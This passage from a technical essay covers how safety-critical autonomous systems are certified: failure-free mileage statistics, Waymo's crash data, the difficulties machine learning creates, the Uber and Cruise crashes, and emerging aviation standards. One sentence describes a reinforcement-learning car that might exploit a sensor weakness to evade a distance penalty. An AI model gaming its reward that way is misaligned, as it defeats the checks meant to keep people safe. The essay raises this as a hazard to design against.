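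e^(−rt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that a system meets a target average interval between failures, testers need a failure-free run about three times as long as that interval, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. A system exactly at the target would still pass one time in twenty.

For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the formula gives about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Road deaths are more frequent. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and in 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match it:

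2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without killing anyone to show that their fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. If their fatality rate is 20% lower than the human rate, they need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If it is 5% lower, they need 215 billion miles. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are much more common than deaths. If nobody gets hurt, 3.9 million miles are enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than the human one.

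Rare failures can take too long to observe even when many copies of a system are tested at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. They doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten copies.

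They also examined a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs testers have already fixed. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, testers would reach the target by removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because common bugs show up early and the remaining ones are rare. Running the tests faster than real time helps with a system that receives one input a month, but a flight-control computer receives ten or more a second, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

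### What earlier evidence can add

A sensible regulator would consider how the manufacturer built a car as well as how many miles it has driven. Bayesian methods let the assessor use that knowledge to form an initial degree of belief about the system, then revise it as test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first considered an assessor who starts with no information about the system. If the system runs for t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's probability that it will run for a further t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability is 50% for another 1,000 hours and 95% for only another 53. A 50% probability of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

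An assessor who starts with a strong belief in a system's reliability can justify a stronger claim, but the claim then rests mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the system has those odds before the test begins. A good development process could justify such a belief. But if all ten products from a process have met their targets, and nothing else is known about the process, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product will miss its target.

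Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied a cautious version of this reasoning to driverless cars. Their assessor states only beliefs they can defend, then makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs. Suppose engineers aimed to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers and, before any road test, the assessor is 90% sure they succeeded, which is odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by only about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and needs to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

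Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that very high confidence requires a near-complete understanding of the design as well as testing. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and cannot see in detail how it works. This limits how far Bayesian methods can make up for an incomplete specification, since they help most with systems that engineers already understand well, which mostly have good specifications.

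Aircraft certifiers face a similar problem, since a new type may make only about a thousand test flights before approval and tens of millions of flights afterwards. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that, at approval, certifiers need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. The argument seems sound, though it means that the evidence is weakest for the earliest passengers.

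### When the formula stops applying

All these figures depend on test conditions matching later use, the system staying the same, and somebody recognising every failure. An aircraft type with a frozen design and standard runways comes fairly close to meeting these requirements, but a robotaxi doesn't.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to the next. The problem can also arise when only the season changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive the same streets in summer. Even though the assessor in the example was 90% sure that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only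 about 120 summer ones. A software update can change the conditions just as much, for example by letting the cars onto freeways.

Open environments also make it hard to keep the system the same, because unforeseen situations keep arising on the streets and developers respond by changing the software. On a strict reading, every release resets the failure-free mileage to zero, even if it fixes a known fault. A bad fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time.

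Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version still counts for a new one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's design and has only a comparison to go on for the new one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

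Crashes are easy to recognise as failures, but fatal crashes are so rare that developers also want to learn from lesser events, and somebody has to decide which of those count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that overrides the car's plan when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to determine whether the braking was necessary. The paper also shows that records which count failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers can make unreliable software look safe, even to an assessor who is trying to be conservative.

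An incomplete specification also limits testing, because testers cannot judge whether the car behaved correctly if they cannot say what it should have done. Streets make this worse because they present many situations that the specification does not list. Software updates add another problem, because old recordings show how other drivers reacted to the old software, not how they would react to the new software.

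The calculation assumes that the system and its environment do not change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Strigini (2025) accepted that this assumption is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because it describes the best case. If a developer has too little evidence to support a claim even when every mile counts in full, the claim is too strong.

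### Simulated miles

Simulation can provide far more test miles than road driving. According to Zhao and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. However, they thought the doubt had moved to the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each result is correct.

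Suppose some unusual road situation causes one death every 100 million miles, and the simulator's builders did not think of it. About a hundred of those deaths would occur in 10 billion miles on real roads, but none would occur in the simulator, however long it ran. The builders could look for such gaps by comparing the simulator with real driving, but for the rarest events they would need the huge real mileage that simulation was supposed to replace. Simulation is still a good way to find faults, but it is much weaker evidence that few remain.

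### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has now driven enough miles to test the pessimistic calculations. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It excludes freeways because it has too few miles on them. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

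| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They are also consistent with RAND's calculation that detecting a 20% fall in injuries would take 161 million miles, since an 80% fall can be detected in far fewer. The benefit varies by type of crash, though. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, compared with the 241 that human drivers would have had, but its reductions in head-on and secondary crashes are not statistically significant.

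Waymo has an interest in these results, but it takes its crash data from reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. An earlier version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), passed peer review. Insurance claims provide a partial check. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

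The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be a tougher standard. It also does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, but its advantage would still be about 74% without that correction.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths and does not report them separately, so its figures do not show how many of the serious crashes were fatal. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required in the RAND calculation, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways, trucks and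 motorcycles.

There are reasons to expect fewer deaths. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and Waymo's software does not speed or drive drunk. When the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans caused the original crashes, so the simulations did not test for new kinds of crashes that automated cars might cause.

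Waymo may fairly soon have direct evidence that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. If the true reduction is 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it. The fleet added roughly 50 million in the second quarter of 2026, so it could reach that total in about a year and a half even without growing. Derek Jones, a software researcher, made a similar point on the mailing list. He called Kalra and Paddock's RAND estimate of 400 years for one test "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can prove before regulators allow mass operation. Waymo's record cannot show that, because the company needed permission to carry passengers before it could collect most of the data.

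Waymo's reduction in serious crashes was 92% in an update at about 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, when it added Atlanta to the analysis. Each update includes all the earlier miles, so the separate city figures are better evidence of whether the results carry over to new places. In Atlanta, Waymo had about 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 56, so the reduction in injury crashes clearly carried over. It had no serious crashes there, but at the human rate only about two would be expected over that distance, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. None of the five areas in the analysis gets appreciable snow, so the data offer little guidance about places that do.

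The record is even weaker evidence about any particular software version, because Waymo pools the data from all its releases. Suppose a new release drives 5 million miles and is twice as dangerous as the average. It would have about seven injury crashes instead of three or four, a difference that could easily be due to chance and would barely change the total. To show that one release matches the human death rate, Waymo would have to freeze the software for about 16 months at the current pace of driving, with no deaths. Waymo instead approves each release on other evidence before deployment, then uses the crash record to check whether its approval process works.

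## What goes wrong when behaviour is learned from data?

Waymo has to approve each software release before that release has a crash record, so it needs evidence about the software itself. For the fuel computer, this evidence was the links between requirements, code and tests. Those links can't be followed through a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In cars, these components are usually neural networks, and they often interpret data from cameras and other sensors.

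A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. To train one to find pedestrians, developers run it on many images that people have labelled. A training program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers then usually freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

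### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Debates about certifying "AI" or "autonomy" often mix up three problems, each of which can occur without the others.

In an open environment, engineers cannot list all the situations the system will meet. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of mobile robots in a work yard that cyclists also use. If the engineers overlook some type of moving object, a robot may swerve the wrong way even though its software does what they specified. This could happen even if people had written all the code by hand.

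The difficulty with a learned component is knowing what it will do. This can be hard even in a closed environment, such as a factory line where a network inspects identical parts under fixed lighting.

When a system keeps changing, the evidence about it goes out of date. This can happen even when the system has no learned components. During flight testing, Boeing expanded MCAS beyond what its safety assessment had covered.

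Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, also separate the difficulty of the task from the limits of the technique, and they treat systems that keep learning in use as a further challenge. These distinctions affect what engineers should do, because replacing a network with hand-written code would not help with the overlooked cyclists, and freezing its weights would not make it easier to understand.

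### What is a pedestrian?

Traditional certification expects complete and correct requirements. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) accept that engineers can trace the requirement "detect pedestrians" up to the hazard of hitting someone. The fuel engineers could also break their requirement down into a condition on the contents of two tanks, but engineers cannot easily do the same for "detect pedestrians". A rule that pedestrians have two visible legs would miss people in long coats, and a rule about upright shapes of human height would include shop mannequins. Engineers could add exceptions to these rules, but those would need further exceptions.

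Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work on driver assistance, suggest that tasks like recognising pedestrians may be impossible to specify fully. They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also rely on examples. Partial rules are still useful, but they only eliminate some wrong answers. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the software can reject anything taller.

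Developers therefore use examples in place of the missing rules. The training data act as a specification that is implicit, because nobody has written down what it requires, and incomplete, because it gives no answer for images outside the set. Developers can check how well the data represent the world by dividing possible scenes according to yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether the person is carrying something. Rueß and Burton note that *n* features give 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty features give about a billion. Many dangerous combinations are so rare that the developers may have no example of them. A network can also give wrong answers on the images it was trained on.

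Developers can instead write requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of people at night in the training set. Reviewers can check this, and it seems well worth doing. But good data do not guarantee that the trained network will behave well.

The remaining error rates are high by the standards of safety engineering. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate for common tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The target for the strictest safety integrity level is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 failures per demand. The comparison is rough, because the standards apply those targets to random hardware faults, not to software, and error rates vary greatly by task. A car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive images, so one miss may be harmless. But whatever causes a miss in one image will probably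 cause one in the next, so engineers cannot multiply the probabilities as if the misses were independent.

### Full coverage from a single test

Suppose a programmer writes the rule "if *a* and *b*, brake", where *a* means that there is an object ahead and *b* means that the car is closing on it fast. Like the valve rule, this one needs three tests for modified condition/decision coverage:

| Object ahead (*a*) | Closing fast (*b*) | Correct result |
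|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brake |
| yes | no | do not brake |
| no | yes | do not brake |

A tiny network can do the same job. Let *a* and *b* be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let the car brake harder as the output approaches 1:

output = s(10*a* + 10*b* − 15), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If both conditions hold, the output is s(5), or about 0.99. If only one holds, it is s(−5), or about 0.01. The code is arithmetic with no branches, so a single test with *a* = *b* = 1 runs all of it. There are no decisions for the stricter criterion to apply to, so the tester can report full coverage.

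Suppose that training had produced −5 instead of −15. With both conditions true, the output is still almost exactly 1, so the network passes the same test with the same full coverage. But with only one condition true, the output is now s(5), and the car brakes when it should not. The three tests for the written rule would have caught this error, but full coverage no longer requires them. A tester could try all four combinations of inputs here, but could not try every possible camera image with a million pixels.

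Some networks do contain branches, for example at units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and testers can count how many of these they have exercised. The count is less informative than it is for ordinary code. No unit exists to meet a particular requirement, so an unexercised unit, unlike Rushby's unreached branches, does not reveal a missing requirement or unwanted code. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised around a US National Science Foundation research programme, still lists the lack of adequate coverage metrics among the limits of testing.

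Traceability fails for the same reason. In the tiny network, an engineer can see that −15 makes the car wait for both conditions. In a large network, training adjusts the weights on all the examples together, and a weight that helps to detect pedestrians at night may also affect how the network detects cyclists by day. No weight can be traced to "detect pedestrians" in the way that a line of code can be traced to the valve requirement. If a tester finds a mistake, there is no faulty line to correct, so developers usually add examples and train again.

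### Hazards are less of a problem

Learning seems to have less effect on the assumption that engineers can identify hazards in advance. A network fails by giving a wrong output for some input, as ordinary software does, and Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing failure analysis still applies. Engineers can ask what happens if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, even if they don't know why it would fail. The FAA's windshear example works in the same way.

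Some hazards are new, though. A driver may trust an assistance system so much that they stop watching the road, which is dangerous even if the system never malfunctions. The edition of ISO 26262 that Salay and colleagues studied considered only harm caused by malfunctions. Another hazard comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train software by rewarding good results. A car penalised for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. Salay and colleagues consider this a fault in the reward, which existing methods can handle once somebody has thought of it. An open environment is more likely to leave the hazard list incomplete.

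### Distribution shift

Certification also assumes known limits on the operating environment. A learned component depends on these limits more than ordinary software does, because its measured error rate applies only to the mix of situations in the test data. Distribution shift occurs when the mix of situations in use differs from the mix in the training or test data.

Suppose a network misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1 in 50 at night, and that 95% of the test images show daylight:

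0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002

The developers measure a miss rate of about 1 in 500. If the cars then do half their work at night, the rate becomes:

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0105

This is about 1 in 95, five times worse, although neither the network nor the pedestrians have changed.

Engineers who know about the problem can collect more night images or keep the cars off the road after dark. They can write such a limit into the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. Conditions that nobody listed are harder to deal with. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), another workshop report, warns that open environments evolve, sometimes change abruptly, and may contain adversaries. Hand-written rules can also meet conditions that their writers missed, as the A320's did at Warsaw. But an engineer can read a rule and work out what it will do in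 a new situation, whereas a large network usually has to be tested in that situation.

### Retraining and learning in use

A frozen network is as fixed as any other software, so learning does not by itself violate the assumption that the design stays as described. Retraining causes the difficulty. An engineer who changes the valve rule can show that the rest of the code is untouched, so much of the old evidence still applies, but retraining may change any of a network's weights. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a structurally different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A retrained network may be better at recognising scooters at dusk but worse at recognising children at noon, so the developers have to test everything again.

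A system that keeps learning in use is harder to certify because the version in service soon differs from the one the certifier approved. If each vehicle learns separately, the vehicles will also differ from one another. Rueß and Burton say it is unclear how current standards could apply to such systems at all, since the standards require engineers to specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Medicine has a milder version of the problem. *Science of Safe AI* reports a lack of statistical tools for retraining models as new patient data arrive while keeping the evaluation rigorous.

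### An early audit of ISO 26262

Salay and colleagues were among the first to examine in detail how machine learning affects the use of a safety standard. They studied the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. Its software part lists 75 development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units, and they judged whether each of the 34 could be used on a learned component.

Some techniques could be applied directly to a neural network, such as testing values at the boundary of an allowed range, because the tester does not need to know what is inside the component. Others needed adapting, such as walk-throughs, because reading the code together tells reviewers little about a network. About 40% did not apply at all. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a set of weights. Many of the strongly recommended techniques carried over, but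 mostly at the lower assurance levels, where less is at stake.

Salay and colleagues thought perception might require machine learning, so they did not conclude that carmakers should avoid it. They wanted the standard to state the intent behind each technique, so that developers could meet it in other ways. The standard could require conventional programming where engineers could specify a function fully, but elsewhere it should require safeguards such as a second recogniser trained on different data. They advised against networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because these have no stable parts for an assessor to examine. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement, adapting the text and proposing additions where they found gaps.

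The 40% figure describes a superseded edition, and standards bodies have since written new documents for machine learning. It is also an unweighted count of techniques, even though losing a naming rule hardly matters and losing a complete specification undermines most of what follows from it.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Two accidents help show how much these problems matter in practice. Neither car had passed anything like aircraft certification. Federal regulators had set no mandatory safety standard for automated driving, and Arizona did not require Uber to apply before testing there. The accidents are therefore not evidence that certification failed, but investigators described both in enough detail to show what the engineers had not known or had not allowed for.

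On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her after that:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
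|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

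The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. So the requirements omitted a foreseeable case. People cross roads this way every day, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), reports that a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock near a school in California in January 2026.

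The changing labels may well have come from a learned component, since developers usually train object classifiers. But rules chosen by Uber's engineers made the errors much more dangerous. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly it could apply the brakes. A rough calculation suggests that, within those limits, the car had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time. A correct path prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough, even with the label "bicycle".

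The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule then suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to slow gradually and sound a warning in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the automatic braking avoided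 the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay and did not report any increase in false hard braking. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version with better recognition identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

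### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the technical causes of the crash, and a law firm to examine the company's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, cautions that both reports probably present Cruise as favourably as possible.

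Learning played a clearer part here than in Tempe. The woman had first walked across the Cruise car's lane. A machine-learning component predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. The software's predicted paths for her and the other car also showed that they might collide, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane.

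The dragging had a different cause. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Pulling over is reasonable after a light scrape but dangerous with somebody under the car. The software had lost track of the woman and wrongly registered a side impact, so the car pulled over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

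The engineers were wrongly assumed to have identified the hazards of the manoeuvre and written a requirement to cover them. Better perception might have prevented the mistake, but so could a simple rule that the car stay still after hitting something unidentified until a person had checked. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and described the defect to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, as this behaviour after a collision.

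Koopman also blames management for removing safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. Cruise lost its California permits because it failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, but that failure came after the injuries and so did not cause them. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials.

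Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so an analyst looking only for broken parts would have had nothing to fix. But an analyst who counted a wrong output from the collision detector as a malfunction could have asked what the car would do next.

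## Can standards for machine learning supply the missing knowledge?

Standards bodies' rules for machine learning keep approval before use and the conventional process for the aircraft or car as a whole. Inside the learned component, they replace the links between requirements and code with evidence about data, training and generalisation (the ability to perform well on new inputs), because nobody can trace a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" to a particular weight in the network. An assessor can instead ask where the training images came from, whether they cover the conditions the car will meet, and how the finished network performs on images not used in training.

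The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published one of the most detailed versions, which it calls "learning assurance", in a March 2024 concept paper. The developer has to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the component meets its requirements, generalises, and stays reliable when its inputs are disturbed.

### Learning assurance, step by step

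In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) uses a runway task to explore how certification might work. A network uses images from an aircraft's camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and the angle between its nose and that line.

The developer first writes down who will use the system, for what, and under which conditions. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and those for the learned component the "operational design domain". The operational domain might specify certain airports, weather and times of day. The operational design domain is more detailed and includes factors that affect only camera images, such as contrast or blur from vibration. It can also be narrower. If the learned component performs badly in heavy rain, the developer can exclude heavy rain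 from its domain even though the aircraft may fly in it.

These conditions determine the data requirements. The developer must state how accurate the images and labels have to be, record where they came from, protect them from corruption and show that they cover the domain. The developer then divides the data into three separate sets: one for adjusting the network's weights during training, one for choosing among candidate networks, and one kept back for the final test.

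During training, developers record the data, tools and settings used to produce each version of a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that these records let engineers investigate an anomaly by tracing the network back to its data. The records restore some traceability, but not back to the requirements.

The developers then measure the trained network's performance on the test set and check how noise and adverse conditions affect it. The last step is implementation. Aircraft computers are less powerful than the machines used for training, so engineers may have to convert the network, which can introduce small differences. They must show that the conversion has not degraded the network, and they build the software itself under DO-178C as usual.

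Every step after the first depends on the list of conditions. EASA expects experts to review that list for correctness and completeness, much as the FAA relies on engineering judgment for the list of hazards. If nobody thinks of a runway where old markings still show beside the new ones, the data team will not collect such images, the test set will not contain any, and the network can pass every later check. Uber's engineers could have followed all these steps without considering people who cross outside a crosswalk.

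### How much a test score can prove

EASA wants developers to calculate numerical upper limits on how badly a network could perform on new data. The simplest limit can be calculated from test-set results, using the same formula as for failure-free miles. To be 95% confident that the runway network makes a serious error on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images, the developer needs about 30,000 test images with no serious errors. Successive frames from one landing are not independent, so this could take something like 30,000 landings, in the same mix of conditions as future flights.

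Learning theory offers a limit that needs no separate test set. If training could have produced any of *N* different networks from *n* independent examples, then with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

A small network with 13,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. With a million training examples, the square root in the formula comes to about 0.38, so a network that made no errors in training could still, under this formula, be wrong 38% of the time. For a network with a million weights, the limit is above 300%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have derived much tighter limits for some networks, but EASA concedes that it does not yet have accepted methods for several of its harder objectives at the highest assurance levels. For now, most of the evidence about a network's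 error rate probably has to come from the test set.

### Low stakes and frozen weights

EASA's 2024 paper covers systems that assist a person and systems that share work with a person who can override them. It addresses supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and begins to address unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. It excludes reinforcement learning and systems that continue to learn while in use, because the weights must be frozen at approval.

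At first, EASA will accept components trained by supervised learning only at assurance level C or below, and those trained by unsupervised learning only at level D. Level C corresponds to "major" failure conditions, so this excludes learned components from functions where an error could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The cap seems sensible, but it works only if the severity rating is right. Boeing rated uncommanded MCAS operation "major", so the cap alone would not have kept out a learned system with the same flaw. Both categories that EASA covers also depend on a person noticing mistakes. EASA (2026) acknowledged in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

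### Rules in draft, and a dispute about evidence

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act and was open for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to those comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said it was expected in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. A technique's inclusion in this draft guidance does not mean that EASA would approve an aircraft that uses it.

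Industry is writing its own standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), has almost the same limits as EASA's paper: supervised learning only, frozen weights and nothing above level C. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE had listed a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on how to handle levels A and B.

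The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which are frozen, from "learning" ones, and starts with learned systems in low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, the pilot makes the decision, and the assurance level is D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of its training, and test results, and the two agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. This is progress, though Collins deliberately chose an easy case.

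The FAA also has doubts about ARP6983, because the draft focuses more on the development process than on the network that ends up in the aircraft. Rushby raised a similar puzzle about DO-178C. The FAA wants applicants to measure the finished network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and its behaviour outside the intended domain. The FAA has the stronger argument, because engineers can run a frozen network on millions of inputs, and good training records will not stop it from being wrong. But the measurements depend on the choice of inputs, so the FAA also needs evidence about the data.

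ARP6983 also changes what it means for software to be correct. The committee told the FAA that a deployed model is either correct or incorrect, like other software, but also that safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are consistent only if the requirement permits some errors. A network that misses one runway in a thousand would then be "correct", and the rest of the system would have to tolerate the misses.

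### Hazards without failures in cars

Carmakers already have a standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for hazards that arise when nothing breaks. It applies when the specification is incomplete, when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation, or when a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way. It therefore covers drivers who trust the system too much, whom the first edition of ISO 26262 left out. It also addresses part of Leveson's complaint about failure-based analysis, although its main method is to search for difficult scenarios.

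Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and they look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Then they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

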